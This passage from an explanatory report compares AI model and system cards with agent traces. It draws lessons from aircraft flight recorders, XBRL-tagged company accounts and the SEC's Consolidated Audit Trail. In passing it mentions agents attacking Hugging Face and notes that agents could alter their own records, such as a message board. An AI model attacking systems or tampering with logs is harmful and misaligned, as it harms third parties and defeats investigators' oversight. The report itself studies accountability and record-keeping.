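| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Even among cards with an evaluation section, only 26.9% mentioned results such as accuracy scores, which is about 4% of all cards. Most of these results were for a whole test set, not for separate groups.

Model-building software generated about 85% of the environmental sections automatically. Tracing software fills in its default fields in much the same way. A section is more likely to stay empty if someone has to find time to write it.

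Practice may have improved since then. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards and found evaluation metrics in more than 90% of them, although the two studies chose and scored cards differently. Only about 20% covered interpretability, or how a model arrives at its outputs.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 large AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, using company reports and other public information. Two people scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, but this doesn't show that transparency fell by that much, because 55 of the indicators were new, only nine were unchanged, some had become stricter, and the list of companies had changed.

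In the 2025 results, 12 of the 13 companies published tests of their models' capabilities when they released them, but only four published tests of the risks. None disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, which matters because a model can score well on questions it has already seen. Wan and colleagues suggest that good capability results help to sell a model, whereas risk results may expose a company to lawsuits.

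Scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM. IBM's score suggests that extensive disclosure is possible under commercial pressure, at least for a company that sells mainly to other businesses. The index assessed models that companies had chosen as their flagships by May 2025, before the EU code appeared and SB 53 took effect, so it cannot show whether either has improved disclosure.

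### Most agents have no card of their own

A developer can build an agent on a well-documented model and publish nothing about the agent itself. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collected public information on 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025, with 45 fields for each. Eight of the fields concerned safety, and the index found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries, or 56%.

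Only four of the 30 agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers disclosed no internal safety test results for 25 of the agents. Some of those 25 may still have been tested, since the index covers only public information. Staufer and colleagues invited the companies to correct their entries, but only four gave substantive comments.

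Nearly all of the agents ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so a regulator could cover most of the underlying models by reading three companies' model cards. But those cards are not enough, according to the index, because an agent's safety also depends on its planning, tools, memory and policies. For example, businesses set up agents in HubSpot's Breeze by filling in templates, and HubSpot cannot anticipate every use of those agents. Customers cannot inspect the model, and they may not know which model's card to read because HubSpot's software selects among OpenAI's models automatically.

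### Why a card cannot replace a trace

The shop's refund went wrong because of the £100 limit, the outdated note and the recall permission. All three came from the shop and did not exist when the developer wrote the model's card, so even an honest and thorough card could not have included them.

A system card for the whole agent would leave out less. It could list the agent's tools, the actions that need a human's approval and the results of tests with those tools. But if the developer sold the agent to thousands of shops, each would still set its own limits and supply its own notes, which the card would not cover.

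Cards and traces also provide different kinds of information. Suppose a card reports that the model picked the wrong one of two similar records in 2% of tests. If the shop's cases resembled the tests, it could expect about 100 mistakes in 5,000 refunds, which would be a good reason to add a check before the payment step. But a regulator could not tell from the card whether the refund on A1010 was one of the mistakes, or what limit applied that day. The trace might show whether that refund was a mistake, but one trace can't show how often the same thing happens elsewhere.

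Some models have no public card when they cause harm. Most of the agents in the July attack on Hugging Face ran on a model for OpenAI's internal use. California's public reporting duty starts when a developer deploys a model. For internal use, the law instead requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk, normally every three months. These summaries may be useful to the state, but they would not record what particular agents did in a test.

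### What it would take to link them

An investigator could use a model card to interpret a trace if both identify the same version of the model. The original proposal included a version field partly so that readers could connect known faults to the right version. Its second sample card covers a model that scores how toxic an online comment is. The first version performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth did much better. An investigator who used the fifth version's results to assess a decision by the first would badly underestimate the chance of an error.

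The table shows where an investigator could look for each part of the refund agent.

| Part of the agent | In a standard trace | In a document |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The model that answered, a recommended field | The EU form lists public versions; California's list has no version field |
| Agent version | Conditionally required | Only in a card for the agent itself, if there is one |
| Instructions and tool definitions | Opt-in fields | The shop's own files, if it keeps old versions |
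| Permission for the refund | No standard field | The shop's own files |

The version name also has to change whenever the model does. Wan and colleagues found that six of the 13 companies, including Amazon and Meta, disclosed no protocol for naming and retiring versions. California's law requires a new report only after a substantial modification, and each large developer describes in its own safety framework how it decides what is substantial. A developer could make a series of small changes that alter how an agent handles refunds without having to publish a new report.

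The EU form has a more exact field, for evidence of the model's authenticity. For a downloadable model, this might be a hash, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. For a model that runs on the developer's servers, the form suggests a web address, which is much weaker evidence because a company can replace the model without changing the address. The field is also meant only for authorities, so the shop could not use it to check which model had answered its requests.

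The last two rows of the table are the shop's responsibility. The shop could give the agent a new version number whenever someone changed its instructions, tools or permissions, and keep a dated copy of each version. An investigator could then use the trace to find the setup in force on the day of the refund. If two permissions were in force at once, the investigator would still need a record of which one the agent used.

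### The case for cards

Cards take little work to produce compared with the records that a detailed investigation needs. Liang and colleagues added cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and each card took a Hugging Face employee about 40 minutes to write. A 200-page system card takes far more work, but a developer writes it once per release, not once per run. A card also contains no customers' messages, so the developer can publish it without the privacy problems that content capture creates.

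Cards are also much easier to compare than traces. Free Systems lists 28 cards from nine companies and lets readers look for gaps in the safety evidence. The *AI Transparency Atlas* used language models to score the documentation of 50 models for less than $3 in total. Comparison can also lead to more disclosure. After Wan and colleagues sent companies their initial results, the companies clarified, corrected or added information, and the average score rose by almost 10 points. These comparisons are possible only because developers publish information under roughly similar headings.

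A public statement also gives outsiders something to check. California's SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models, and the state's Attorney General enforces the law. The ban does not cover statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, or ordinary claims about how accurately an agent handles payments, which would fall under general rules on deceptive advertising. Developers can also redact trade secrets and security details, but they must keep the unredacted text for five years.

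To check a claim, readers need to know how the developer tested it. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that evaluation reports state who did the testing, what they tested and how, what access they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the results. Developers can add these facts to an existing model card or system card.

A regulator could then test published claims against traces. Suppose that, according to its system card, an agent asks the user for confirmation before 98% of payments, and the regulator obtains traces of 200 payment runs from a shop that uses the agent. About four should lack a confirmation. If 60 do, the claim may be wrong, or the shop may have told the agent to stop asking. The shop's instructions to the agent would help show which, but the traces include them only if the shop turned on content capture before the runs.

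## What do flight recorders show about choosing what to record?

The shop can leave content capture off, but governments require large passenger aircraft to carry two recorders. The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude and airspeed, and the cockpit voice recorder stores the pilots' speech and other sounds. A regulator decides which measurements, called parameters, the data recorder must hold. In the early 1990s the American list had too few parameters for investigators to explain two fatal crashes, and the argument over how to extend it went on for years.

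### Two crashes with one measurement missing

On 3 March 1991, United Airlines flight 585, a Boeing 737, rolled to the right on its approach to Colorado Springs, pitched nose down and hit the ground almost vertically. All 25 people on board died. The data recorder recorded five parameters: altitude, airspeed, heading, vertical acceleration and the times when the pilots used the radio. It did not record the position of the rudder, the hinged panel on the tail that swings the nose left or right.

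The rudder was an obvious possible cause, because crews on the same plane had twice reported "abrupt, uncommanded rudder movement" in the week before the crash, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fatal Flight Record*. The voice recording contained screams but little to explain them. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents, spent 21 months on the case but "could not identify conclusive evidence" of a cause, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *U.S. Report* (1993).

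On 8 September 1994, USAir flight 427, another 737, flew into the turbulent wake of a jet ahead of it near Pittsburgh, rolled left and crashed, killing all 132 people aboard. Its flight recorder tracked 13 parameters, two more than the law required, including engine speeds and the position of the column that raises and lowers the nose. But it did not record the rudder's position either. The NTSB's *Uncontrolled Descent and Collision With Terrain* (1999) lists other data that would have helped in both cases: the positions of the rudder pedals, the control wheel and the other control surfaces, and the aircraft's sideways acceleration.

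Investigators could work out by simulation from the USAir plane's recorded motion that the rudder had swung as far left as the force of the air allowed, but not why. Either a pilot had pushed the left pedal and held it down for more than 20 seconds, or a pilot had pushed the right pedal and the rudder had moved the wrong way. Both explanations fit the 13 recorded parameters, much as two different permissions fit the trace of the shop's refund.

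The NTSB needed four and a half years to choose between them. Its investigators flew aircraft through wakes and examined hardware from dozens of planes. Specialists from the US Navy, NASA and the Interstate Aviation Committee, a body of former Soviet states, studied the pilots' speech and breathing on the voice recording for signs of physical strain. The hydraulic valve that controls the rudder has two slides, one inside the other. Tests showed that if the outer slide jammed off centre and the inner one travelled too far, fluid would push the rudder in the opposite direction to the pilot's command. The jam might leave no obvious mark. In June 1996, a third 737, Eastwind Airlines flight 517, had a similar upset, but its crew regained control and could describe what had happened.

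In March 1999, the NTSB concluded that the rudder of flight 427 had "most likely" reversed. It reached the same conclusion about flight 585 in *Uncontrolled Descent and Collision With Terrain* (2001), ten years after that crash. The NTSB wrote "most likely" because data were missing. In a submission summarised in AVweb's *USAir 427*, Boeing called the recorder's information "inadequate to prove definitive events" and proposed measures against both aircraft faults and pilot error.

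Other aircraft of the time recorded far more. Less than eight weeks after the USAir crash, an ATR-72 whose recorder tracked about 115 parameters crashed at Roselawn, Indiana. The NTSB soon narrowed its inquiry to movements of the ailerons, the panels on the wings that make an aircraft roll, and issued urgent recommendations within days. The 737 investigators spent years inferring facts that a sensor could have recorded. The recorders may not account for the whole difference between the two investigations, because some accidents are easier to explain than others.

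### How the list grew to 88

The NTSB can only recommend changes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, decides whether to require them. In February 1995, the NTSB urgently asked the FAA to make every 737 record seven more measurements by the end of that year: sideways acceleration, the pilots' inputs for pitch, roll and yaw, and the positions of the control surfaces those inputs are supposed to move. With recordings of both the pedal and rudder positions, an investigator can see whether the rudder moved as the pedal input commanded.

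The FAA agreed with the aim but called the deadline "an extremely aggressive schedule" that would ground many aircraft. It convened a working group of airlines, manufacturers, pilots and its own staff, in which the NTSB had only an advisory role. The group met for several months and produced no formal recommendation. The Eastwind upset came almost six months after the NTSB's proposed deadline, and that plane's recorder still did not record rudder or pedal positions.

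The FAA's *Revisions to Digital Flight Data Recorder Rules* (1997) finally extended the list and set different requirements for old and new aircraft. The table gives the main groups. An acquisition unit collects and digitises signals for the recorder.

| Aircraft | Parameters before | Parameters required | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built by 11 October 1991, no acquisition unit | 11 | 17 or 18 | August 2001 |
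| Built by 11 October 1991, with the unit | 17 | 17 to 22 | August 2001 |
| Built after 11 October 1991 | Up to 29 | 34 | August 2001 |
| Newly built from August 2000 | 29 | 57 | On delivery |
| Newly built from August 2002 | 29 | 88 | On delivery |

Rudder pedal input is number 14 on the list and rudder position is number 17. Number 88 is the force pilots apply to the controls, which can help distinguish a pilot pushing a pedal from a pedal moving by itself.

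The NTSB was still dissatisfied, and in 1999 it asked for more parameters on the 737, including the signals from the yaw damper, a device that moves the rudder without moving the pedals. It also found that the FAA's slowness had "significantly hampered" investigators. The FAA's *Revisions to Digital Flight Data Recorder Regulations for Boeing 737 Airplanes* (2008) added parameters for 737s built after August 2000, under a docket that dates from 1999.

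### The case against recording more

The FAA estimated that upgrading existing aircraft would cost $316.3 million over four years, after discounting. For jets, about a fifth of the cost was revenue lost while aircraft were out of service. The FAA thought the rule might prevent one or two accidents over 20 years and save up to 143 lives. Even if it saved all 143, the cost would be about $2.2 million per life. The FAA admitted that recorders prevent accidents only if someone learns from the data and fixes the fault.

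Fairchild, which made small airliners, argued that planes with 10 to 19 seats had no history of unexplained accidents, and that airlines could save more lives by spending the money on their operations. Piedmont Airlines objected to a "one size fits all" rule that two 737 crashes had prompted. These objections were reasonable, and the FAA made a similar one against the NTSB. It calculated that a two-year deadline would cost up to $170.6 million more, and argued that the deadline might divert Boeing from redesigning the rudder, which could prevent a crash directly. The FAA still extended the rule to other types of aircraft, because nobody could be sure that an unexplained fault would occur only on the 737.

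The cost figures came mainly from the airlines that would have to pay. The pilots' union suggested checking them with the equipment makers, but the FAA thought this would add little. NTSB staff had already found reason to doubt the figures while watching mechanics fit the new sensors. The airlines had assumed that the rear toilets would have to be removed to run wires from the tail, but installers said the wires could go through existing openings, which could save 150 hours of labour.

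Airlines also responded differently to the same deadline. Southwest began upgrading 148 of its 737s in July 1996, a year before the final rule. It chose to fit acquisition units that the rule did not require, at $70,000 per plane, so it could add parameters later. By contrast, a MetroJet 737 that suffered an upset in February 1999 was due for heavy maintenance the next month, but the airline had scheduled its recorder upgrade for March 2001.

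Several companies asked to calculate some parameters instead of recording them. Airbus wanted the rule to accept data that were "able to be determined" from other measurements. A team at West Virginia University offered software called a virtual flight data recorder, which would use a neural network to reconstruct most of the new parameters from the data of an old 11-parameter recorder. It would cost $800 to $1,000 per aircraft. The FAA still required direct recording, mainly because the NTSB argued that derived data depended on too many other variables.

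The 737 crashes support the NTSB's view. Pedals and rudder normally move together, so a network trained on ordinary flights would probably infer from a left rudder that the pilot had pressed the left pedal. In a reversal, that inference would wrongly attribute the rudder's movement to the pilot.

Japan Airlines told the FAA that its acquisition units were almost full of parameters it had chosen for its own monitoring, a problem that anyone who runs AI agents will recognize. It said rearranging them would take months and cost several million dollars. The FAA replied that airlines could record whatever else they liked, but had to make room for the required parameters first.

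### Making the numbers readable

Besides naming each parameter, the rule sets its range, accuracy and resolution, and how often the recorder must take a reading. A rudder can move a long way in a second, so one reading per second might miss an important movement. The NTSB wanted pedal forces on the 737 recorded at least twice a second.

Some aircraft smooth a sensor's signal before recording it. This suits a cockpit display, where a flickering needle is distracting, but it can hide a sudden movement. The NTSB warned about this in its comments on the 1997 rule. After American Airlines flight 587 crashed in New York in 2001, investigators had to estimate the rudder's real positions because the recorder held smoothed ones. The FAA's *Filtered Flight Data* (2010) now bans smoothing for certain parameters unless the airline can show how to reconstruct the original signal accurately.

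Investigators also need documentation to decode the data. A recorder's raw output is a string of ones and zeros, commonly divided into "words" of 12 bits. A layout document gives each parameter's position in the string and the formula for converting the stored number into a measurement. Suppose a rudder can move 30 degrees either way, and the recorder stores its position as a number N from 0 to 4,095. The angle in degrees is −30 + 60 × N/4,095, with left as negative, so a stored value of 1,365 means 10 degrees left. If the document wrongly gave the range as 25 degrees either way, the same value would decode as about 8.3 degrees left. Without any document, nobody would know that 1,365 referred to the rudder.

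The 1997 rule therefore requires airlines to keep enough documentation to convert the recorded data. The shop does not have to keep such documentation for the attributes its developers invent.

A detailed minimum list of what to record needs an authority that will keep correcting it after publication. FAA's *Revisions to Digital Flight Data Recorder Requirements* (2002) widened the permitted ranges for some parameters because certain aircraft could not comply without costly changes that the FAA had never intended. FAA's *Digital Flight Data Recorder Requirements* (2003) relaxed further specifications and excused more aircraft models.

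### How many hours to keep

Both kinds of recorder continuously overwrite their oldest data. Data recorders on large aircraft have long kept 25 hours of data. Cockpit voice recorders kept only 30 minutes until the FAA's *Revisions to Cockpit Voice Recorder and Digital Flight Data Recorder Regulations* (2008) raised the minimum to two hours for most airliners. In a crash, even 30 minutes may be enough, because the loss of power stops the recording. The tape from USAir flight 427 ran for just under 31 minutes and included the whole upset.

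A short recording loop works much less well when the aircraft survives. On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused door blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 soon after it left Portland, Oregon. The pilots landed safely, but nobody cut the power to the voice recorder in time, and it recorded over the emergency, so the NTSB had no audio of how the crew communicated and handled the failure. *FAA Issues New Guidance to Prevent CVR Data Loss* (Godlewski, 2026) reports that, more than two years later, the loss prompted the FAA to issue a safety alert on preserving recordings.

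A procedure of this kind depends on someone remembering it after a frightening flight, so a longer loop is more reliable. Europe has required 25 hours of audio on large new airliners since 2021, and the FAA proposed the same length for new aircraft a month before the Alaska accident. In May 2024, Congress wrote the 25-hour requirement into law and gave airlines six years to upgrade existing passenger aircraft. Memory had become cheap long before that, so there was no longer a technical reason for the two-hour limit.

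### The dispute over cockpit video

Flight recorders can capture 88 parameters and clear cockpit audio without showing who did what. In June 2025, Air India flight 171 crashed shortly after take-off from Ahmedabad. According to the preliminary report by Indian investigators, the data recorder showed both engines' fuel switches moving to "cutoff" about a second apart. On the voice recording, one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replied that he had not. The report did not identify the speakers. A cockpit camera might have shown whose hand, if anyone's, was on the switches.

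The NTSB has recommended crash-protected cockpit cameras on airliners since 2000, but the FAA declined to require them. Pilots' unions oppose cameras mainly because of privacy, since recordings could leak and the families of dead pilots might find the footage online. The unions also argue that video can be misinterpreted and that better data recording would reveal more about the aircraft. Their fear of leaks is reasonable, because cockpit audio has reached the public before. The argument for better data recording is weaker in cases like the Air India crash, where the aircraft's data can show that a switch moved but not who moved it.

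Content capture raises a similar conflict between explaining what happened and protecting privacy. Aviation has partly managed this conflict by having separate rules for recording and access. An airline cannot turn off the voice recorder to protect a pilot's privacy, but the law restricts who may hear the recording afterwards.

### Why pilots and airlines accept recording

US law forbids the NTSB to publish cockpit audio or video, though it may release a transcript of the relevant parts. Lawyers in a civil case can obtain a recording only if a judge decides that a fair trial requires it, and the judge must then keep it confidential. The FAA's own rules prevent it from using the voice recording to fine a pilot or take away a licence. Many airlines voluntarily analyse data from routine flights, and the FAA has promised not to use data from approved programmes for enforcement, except in cases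 of crime or deliberate wrongdoing.

These limits apply only to the use of particular records. A pilot can still lose a licence on other evidence, and prosecutors may pursue a crime. Investigators can also still discuss a crew's conduct. In September 2026, they released details from a cargo plane's data recorder that raised questions about the two pilots' actions, three days after the plane crashed in Miami (Rose, 2026, *Investigators release information from flight data recorder in Miami plane crash*). Without some protection, pilots would have a strong reason to resist the recording of every new parameter, or to talk less freely in the cockpit.

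The NTSB's independence matters as much. Boeing, USAir, the pilots' union and the FAA supplied experts to the investigation of flight 427, but the NTSB wrote the conclusions. It found that the rudder system the FAA had certified was "not reliably redundant". The FAA might have found it hard to write that about its own decision. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had much less freedom, because OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and could redact their report.

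The recorder also has to survive the accident. The impact damaged both of flight 427's recorders inside and out, but the memory and the tape remained readable. Modern recorders must withstand a shock of 3,400 times the force of gravity and an hour in a fire at 1,100°C. Agents' records need protection from the agents themselves, which may be able to alter them, as OpenAI's agents could have altered their message board.

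### How well does the comparison fit agents?

The comparison with flight recorders fits best when deciding which facts to record. The 737 recorders held the results of the rudder's movement but not the command behind it. Similarly, the shop's trace shows the refund without the permission for it. In both cases, the missing fact was the one needed to assign responsibility.

The comparison is weaker for deciding what to put on the list. The FAA could defend its 88 parameters by saying that they involve functions common to all aircraft. Every airliner has an altitude and a heading, measured in agreed units, and a handful of companies make most of the fleet. The FAA also approves each design before it carries passengers. By contrast, an agent with a command line can do almost anything a computer can do, thousands of companies build agents, and in most cases no authority inspects them first. A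 list of possible actions would never be complete, so any minimum list for agents would have to focus on information that applies to every action, such as who authorised it.

Agents also change faster than aircraft. Taking four years to upgrade aircraft was tolerable because they fly for decades, but OpenTelemetry's AI conventions went through six versions in about a year. However, adding a field to software is easier than upgrading an aircraft's recorder because it requires no new wiring. If a few widely used frameworks added the field, many companies could receive it in a routine update, although someone would still have to supply a truthful value.

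Aviation law partly addresses designs that the standard list does not anticipate. Under the FAA's certification rules, someone must evaluate any "novel or unique" feature of an aircraft to determine whether the recorder needs extra parameters for it. The NTSB thought the 737's unusual rudder mechanism justified adding some. The European draft on AI logging also ties some requirements to each system's hazards, but it has no fixed baseline list like the FAA's.

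Two other differences make an agent's record harder to use. A crash is hard to miss, so 25 hours of data is usually enough, but a mistaken refund can go unnoticed for weeks. In aviation, the agency that investigates is also separate from the one that punishes, whereas under the AI Act a company reports a serious incident to an authority that can take enforcement action against it. The company therefore has a reason to record no more than the law requires.

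## What happened when company accounts became machine-readable?

The FAA could fix a list of 88 measurements because airliners have much the same parts. Companies vary far more. A bank reports losses on loans, for example, and a mining company reports the cost of restoring land. When the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share markets and listed companies, wanted accounts that software could read, it adopted a long standard list of items and let companies add to it. OpenTelemetry also lets developers invent attributes, so company accounts offer some evidence of how well such additions work.

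### A tag on every figure

Charles Hoffman, an accountant in Tacoma, Washington, began work in 1998 on what became XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language), with backing from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Before XBRL, anyone who wanted to compare 500 companies had to copy figures from 500 documents or pay a data company to do it. In XBRL, each figure has a tag for what it measures, along with the company, the period and the unit.

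The SEC let companies tag their accounts voluntarily from 2005 and made tagging compulsory in a rule it adopted in January 2009. The largest companies, with more than $5 billion of publicly traded shares, began that summer. Other large companies followed in 2010 and the rest in 2011. In its first year, a company had to tag each figure in its main statements but could tag each footnote as a single block of text. After that, it also had to tag the individual numbers in the footnotes.

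The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that writes US accounting rules, also writes the list of standard tags, known as a taxonomy, and updates it every year. FASB can therefore define a tag by reference to a particular accounting rule and add new tags when the rule changes.

### One cost under two tags

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, make similar machines. In their 2025 accounts, Alder reports $40 million of "research and development" and Birch reports $60 million of "product engineering". Both figures are mostly salaries of engineers who design new products.

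| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Line in the printed accounts | Research and development | Product engineering |
| Tag | ResearchAndDevelopmentExpense | ProductEngineeringCosts |
| Source of the tag | FASB's taxonomy | Birch |
| Period and unit | 2025, US dollars | 2025, US dollars |
| Value | 40,000,000 | 60,000,000 |

An SEC analyst who wants the two companies' total research and development expense for 2025 searches for figures tagged ResearchAndDevelopmentExpense. The search returns Alder's $40 million but misses Birch's figure, because its tag has a different name, so the analyst gets less than half of the real total of $100 million. The analyst gets no warning, because both filings are valid XBRL. Someone who read the two filings side by side would probably notice the problem in a minute.

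The analyst could still find the missing cost in other ways. Each filing also records how figures add up, so Birch's filing shows that its custom item is part of total operating expenses. The analyst could look for companies with large expenses outside the standard tags and read the labels, although this would be slow for thousands of filings. The SEC doesn't require companies to link custom tags to standard ones, but the European Union generally requires listed companies to link each tag they create to the closest standard tag with a wider meaning. This makes custom figures easier to find, because a search can follow the links.

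Custom tags are sometimes correct. If Birch's figure included repairs for existing customers, the standard tag would be wrong, and using it would inflate the total. A ban on custom tags would push companies to report different costs under the same tag, which would be harder to detect than a missing figure.

### Errors and unnecessary tags

SEC staff who reviewed early filings in 2011 found many custom tags where a suitable standard tag existed. They also found values with the wrong sign or scale. For example, printed accounts often show money paid out in brackets, but the tag for income taxes paid already means a payment, so its value should be positive. If a company turned the brackets into a minus sign, software would read the value as a negative tax payment.

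In 2014, the staff reported that the use of custom tags in filings up to October 2013 had fallen steadily among the largest companies but not among smaller ones. The staff suggested that some of the outside firms that prepared smaller companies' filings might be partly responsible. A regulator of AI agents might see something similar, since many small companies will take whatever fields their software vendor supplies.

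The SEC does not require auditors to check the tags. A rule it adopted in 2018 requires companies to put the tags inside the document that people read, rather than in a separate file. This makes it harder for the tagged figure to differ from the printed one, but a company can still choose the wrong tag.

### What tagging changed

Tagging seems to have led companies to disclose more. *The Impact of Information Processing Costs on Firm Disclosure Choice* (Blankespoor, 2019) used the staggered start of the mandate to compare companies that had just begun detailed tagging of their footnotes with similar companies that had not. The first group increased the quantity of numbers in their footnotes relative to the second. Two other methods of isolating the effect gave the same result. The pattern across types of footnote suggested that companies were responding both to regulators and to other readers.

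The result is a little surprising, because each extra number needed another tag. Blankespoor argues that tags made footnotes easier to read, so companies expected more scrutiny of what they disclosed. More numbers do not necessarily mean better information, but the study suggests that a format can change what companies choose to report, as well as how easily others can search it.

*Effects of the SEC's XBRL mandate on financial reporting comparability* (Dhole, Lobo and colleagues, 2015) compared companies' accounts before and after the SEC required tagging and found that they had become less comparable, the opposite of what the SEC intended. One likely reason is that companies used tags they had created themselves. But the study covers only the first years, when companies were still learning the system, and other changes in that period could have contributed.

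### The campaign to exempt smaller companies

Small companies complained about the cost from the start. In the mid-2010s, some members of Congress proposed making tagging optional for recently listed companies and, for several years, for those with annual revenue below $250 million. Opponents estimated that the exemption would cover more than 60% of public companies. The House passed versions of it more than once, but none became law.

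Tagging was still a burden for small companies, though its cost had fallen. An AICPA survey published in 2018 put the average annual cost at about $5,500 for companies worth less than $75 million, 45% lower than in 2014. The AICPA had helped create XBRL, so it was not a neutral source. Opponents of the exemption argued that small companies attract few analysts, and investors may have no other cheap way to compare them. An exemption would also have removed the companies with the most custom tags from the data without giving anyone a reason to improve their tagging.

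Congress later moved in the other direction with the Financial Data Transparency Act of 2022, which requires US financial regulators to adopt common standards for the data they already collect. The data must be searchable, and the standards must include a non-proprietary identifier for each reporting organisation, available under an open licence. The act does not require companies to report new facts. It also allows the SEC to scale its requirements to avoid unjustified burdens on smaller companies, so people can still argue over exemptions in each agency's rules.

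Nine agencies proposed joint standards in August 2024 but missed the December 2024 deadline for finalizing them. Each agency's own rules are due two years after the joint rule, so the delay pushed back the later stages too.

### Why the 2010 flash crash was hard to reconstruct

Company accounts summarise months of activity, whereas an agent's trace records individual steps. The SEC's closest equivalent to a trace is the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database that tracks each order to buy or sell shares or options from one firm to the next. It grew out of the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index dropped about 9% in under an hour, according to CFO Brew's *SEC eliminates collection of names, addresses from Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025). The SEC and the futures regulator published preliminary findings within two weeks but did not finish their main report until the end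 of September.

The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes several overlapping systems of trading records. For decades, brokers answered questions about trades on blue paper forms. An electronic version, still known as "blue sheets", replaced these in the late 1980s. It covers only completed trades, so it would not show a sudden withdrawal of orders, which can move a price before anyone trades. Two other audit trails did cover orders, one for shares on the Nasdaq exchange and the other for options. The SEC obtained them through legal settlements in 1996 and 2000.

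Investigators struggled to combine these systems. The SEC had noted in 2016 that some sources could not be linked accurately because they "do not have key fields in common". Converting one format into another also introduced errors. A regulator would have similar trouble joining the shop's trace to its payment provider's ledger without a shared order number.

### How the audit trail follows an order

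Suppose a customer asks broker A to buy 1,000 shares. Broker A passes the order to broker B, which sends it to an exchange. The exchange sells the customer 600 shares, and broker B cancels the remaining 400.

| Event | Who reports it | Identifiers in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Customer places the order | Broker A | A's order number and A's code for the account |
| A sends the order to B | Both brokers | A shared number for the transfer |
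| B sends the order to the exchange | B and the exchange | A second shared number |
| 600 shares trade; B cancels 400 | B and the exchange | The exchange's order number |

The table simplifies the reports but shows the method the CAT uses. The CAT's operator matches the identifiers from each firm to link events into what the SEC calls a "daisy chain", then gives every event in the chain the same order number. A trace joins its spans in a similar way, except that the law requires firms to supply the CAT's links, even when the order passes between competitors.

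Two firms report each transfer, so each report can be checked against the other. If broker A reports sending an order and broker B reports nothing, the operator can see that a record is missing. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack applied the same principle by comparing OpenAI's transcripts with the message board. An association of trading firms wants the SEC to drop some of these double reports as duplicates, which would save money but probably make omissions harder to detect.

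Firms report each day's activity to the CAT by 8 a.m. the next day and learn of initial errors by noon. They have until the third day to send corrections, and regulators receive the corrected and linked records by the sixth. The operator accepts reports in a range of formats and has to convert them, and SEC staff have found that this causes further problems when they interpret the data. In April 2026, more than a decade after adopting the rule that created the CAT, the SEC asked whether it should require a common standard for these reports, such as the FIX protocol that many trading firms already use to send orders.

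### Twelve years from rule to full operation

The SEC had the exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the body through which US brokers regulate themselves, design the CAT. Rule 613, which the SEC adopted in July 2012, required them to submit a joint plan and then build and run the system. These organisations understood trading systems and had regulatory duties of their own, but most exchanges are also profit-making companies that the SEC regulates.

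The SEC approved their plan in November 2016. The exchanges hired Thesys, a technology company, but missed the November 2017 deadline to begin reporting, and in 2019 they replaced Thesys with a FINRA subsidiary. Brokers began reporting in phases in 2020, and the group reported full implementation in July 2024, nearly eight years after the plan's approval. The SEC had expected a shorter transition, estimating in 2016 that firms would have to report to old and new systems in parallel for no more than two and a half years.

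Regulators used the data before the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) was complete. FINRA retired the older audit trail for shares in September 2021. In *Statement on Order Approving CAT Revised Funding Model*, SEC commissioner Lizarraga (2023) wrote that the unfinished CAT was already informing new rules and the analysis of how well brokers carried out customers' orders.

### Why it cost so much more than expected

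In 2016, the SEC estimated that the CAT would cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The table uses the budgets that the exchanges and FINRA approved.

| Budget | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| SEC estimate, 2016 | $55.8 million |
| 2025, as first approved | $248 million |
| 2025, after a revision in November | $188 million |
| 2026 | $156 million |

Volume explains much of the overrun. The 2016 plan expected about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the CAT processed 154 trillion events in 2024. If records and events are roughly equivalent, the plan budgeted about $3.80 per million, while the first 2025 budget comes to about $1.60 per million at 2024's volume. The system may therefore have been cheaper per event than planned but still cost more than four times as much in total. Much of the extra data came from options markets, where the median daily number of price quotes grew from about 8.8 billion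 in January 2017 to about 244 billion in March 2025.

The reductions since then came partly from recording and processing less. The SEC let the operator move some older data to cheaper storage, link orders more slowly and offer a simpler search tool. In March 2026, it approved shorter retention and fewer reporting duties, according to XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026). One of that month's changes removed the identification numbers the SEC gives to large traders. An industry group had suggested using those numbers to find traders who should have registered but had not, and the SEC has since had to ask whether another method would work.

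### Who decides and who pays

Each exchange has one vote on the committee that runs the CAT, as does FINRA, but a few companies own most of the exchanges. In October 2025, FINRA complained that four groups controlled 21 of the 27 votes. That is enough to decide any question, since even a two-thirds majority takes only 18.

Brokers pay much of the bill but have no vote. They sit on an advisory committee, and one trading firm, Citadel, told the SEC that the exchanges could ignore the committee's recommendations and had done so. The SEC cannot simply give brokers a vote, because a federal appeals court ruled in 2022, in a case about a similar plan, that the law allows only the exchanges and FINRA to vote.

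In 2023, the SEC approved a funding model that let exchanges pass their share of the audit trail's cost on to brokers. A court struck it down in July 2025, mainly because the SEC had not adequately justified that provision, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*. Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025) reports that two months later the SEC moved to cut costs. Under the interim model the SEC approved in March 2026, the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker each pay a third of the fee on a trade.

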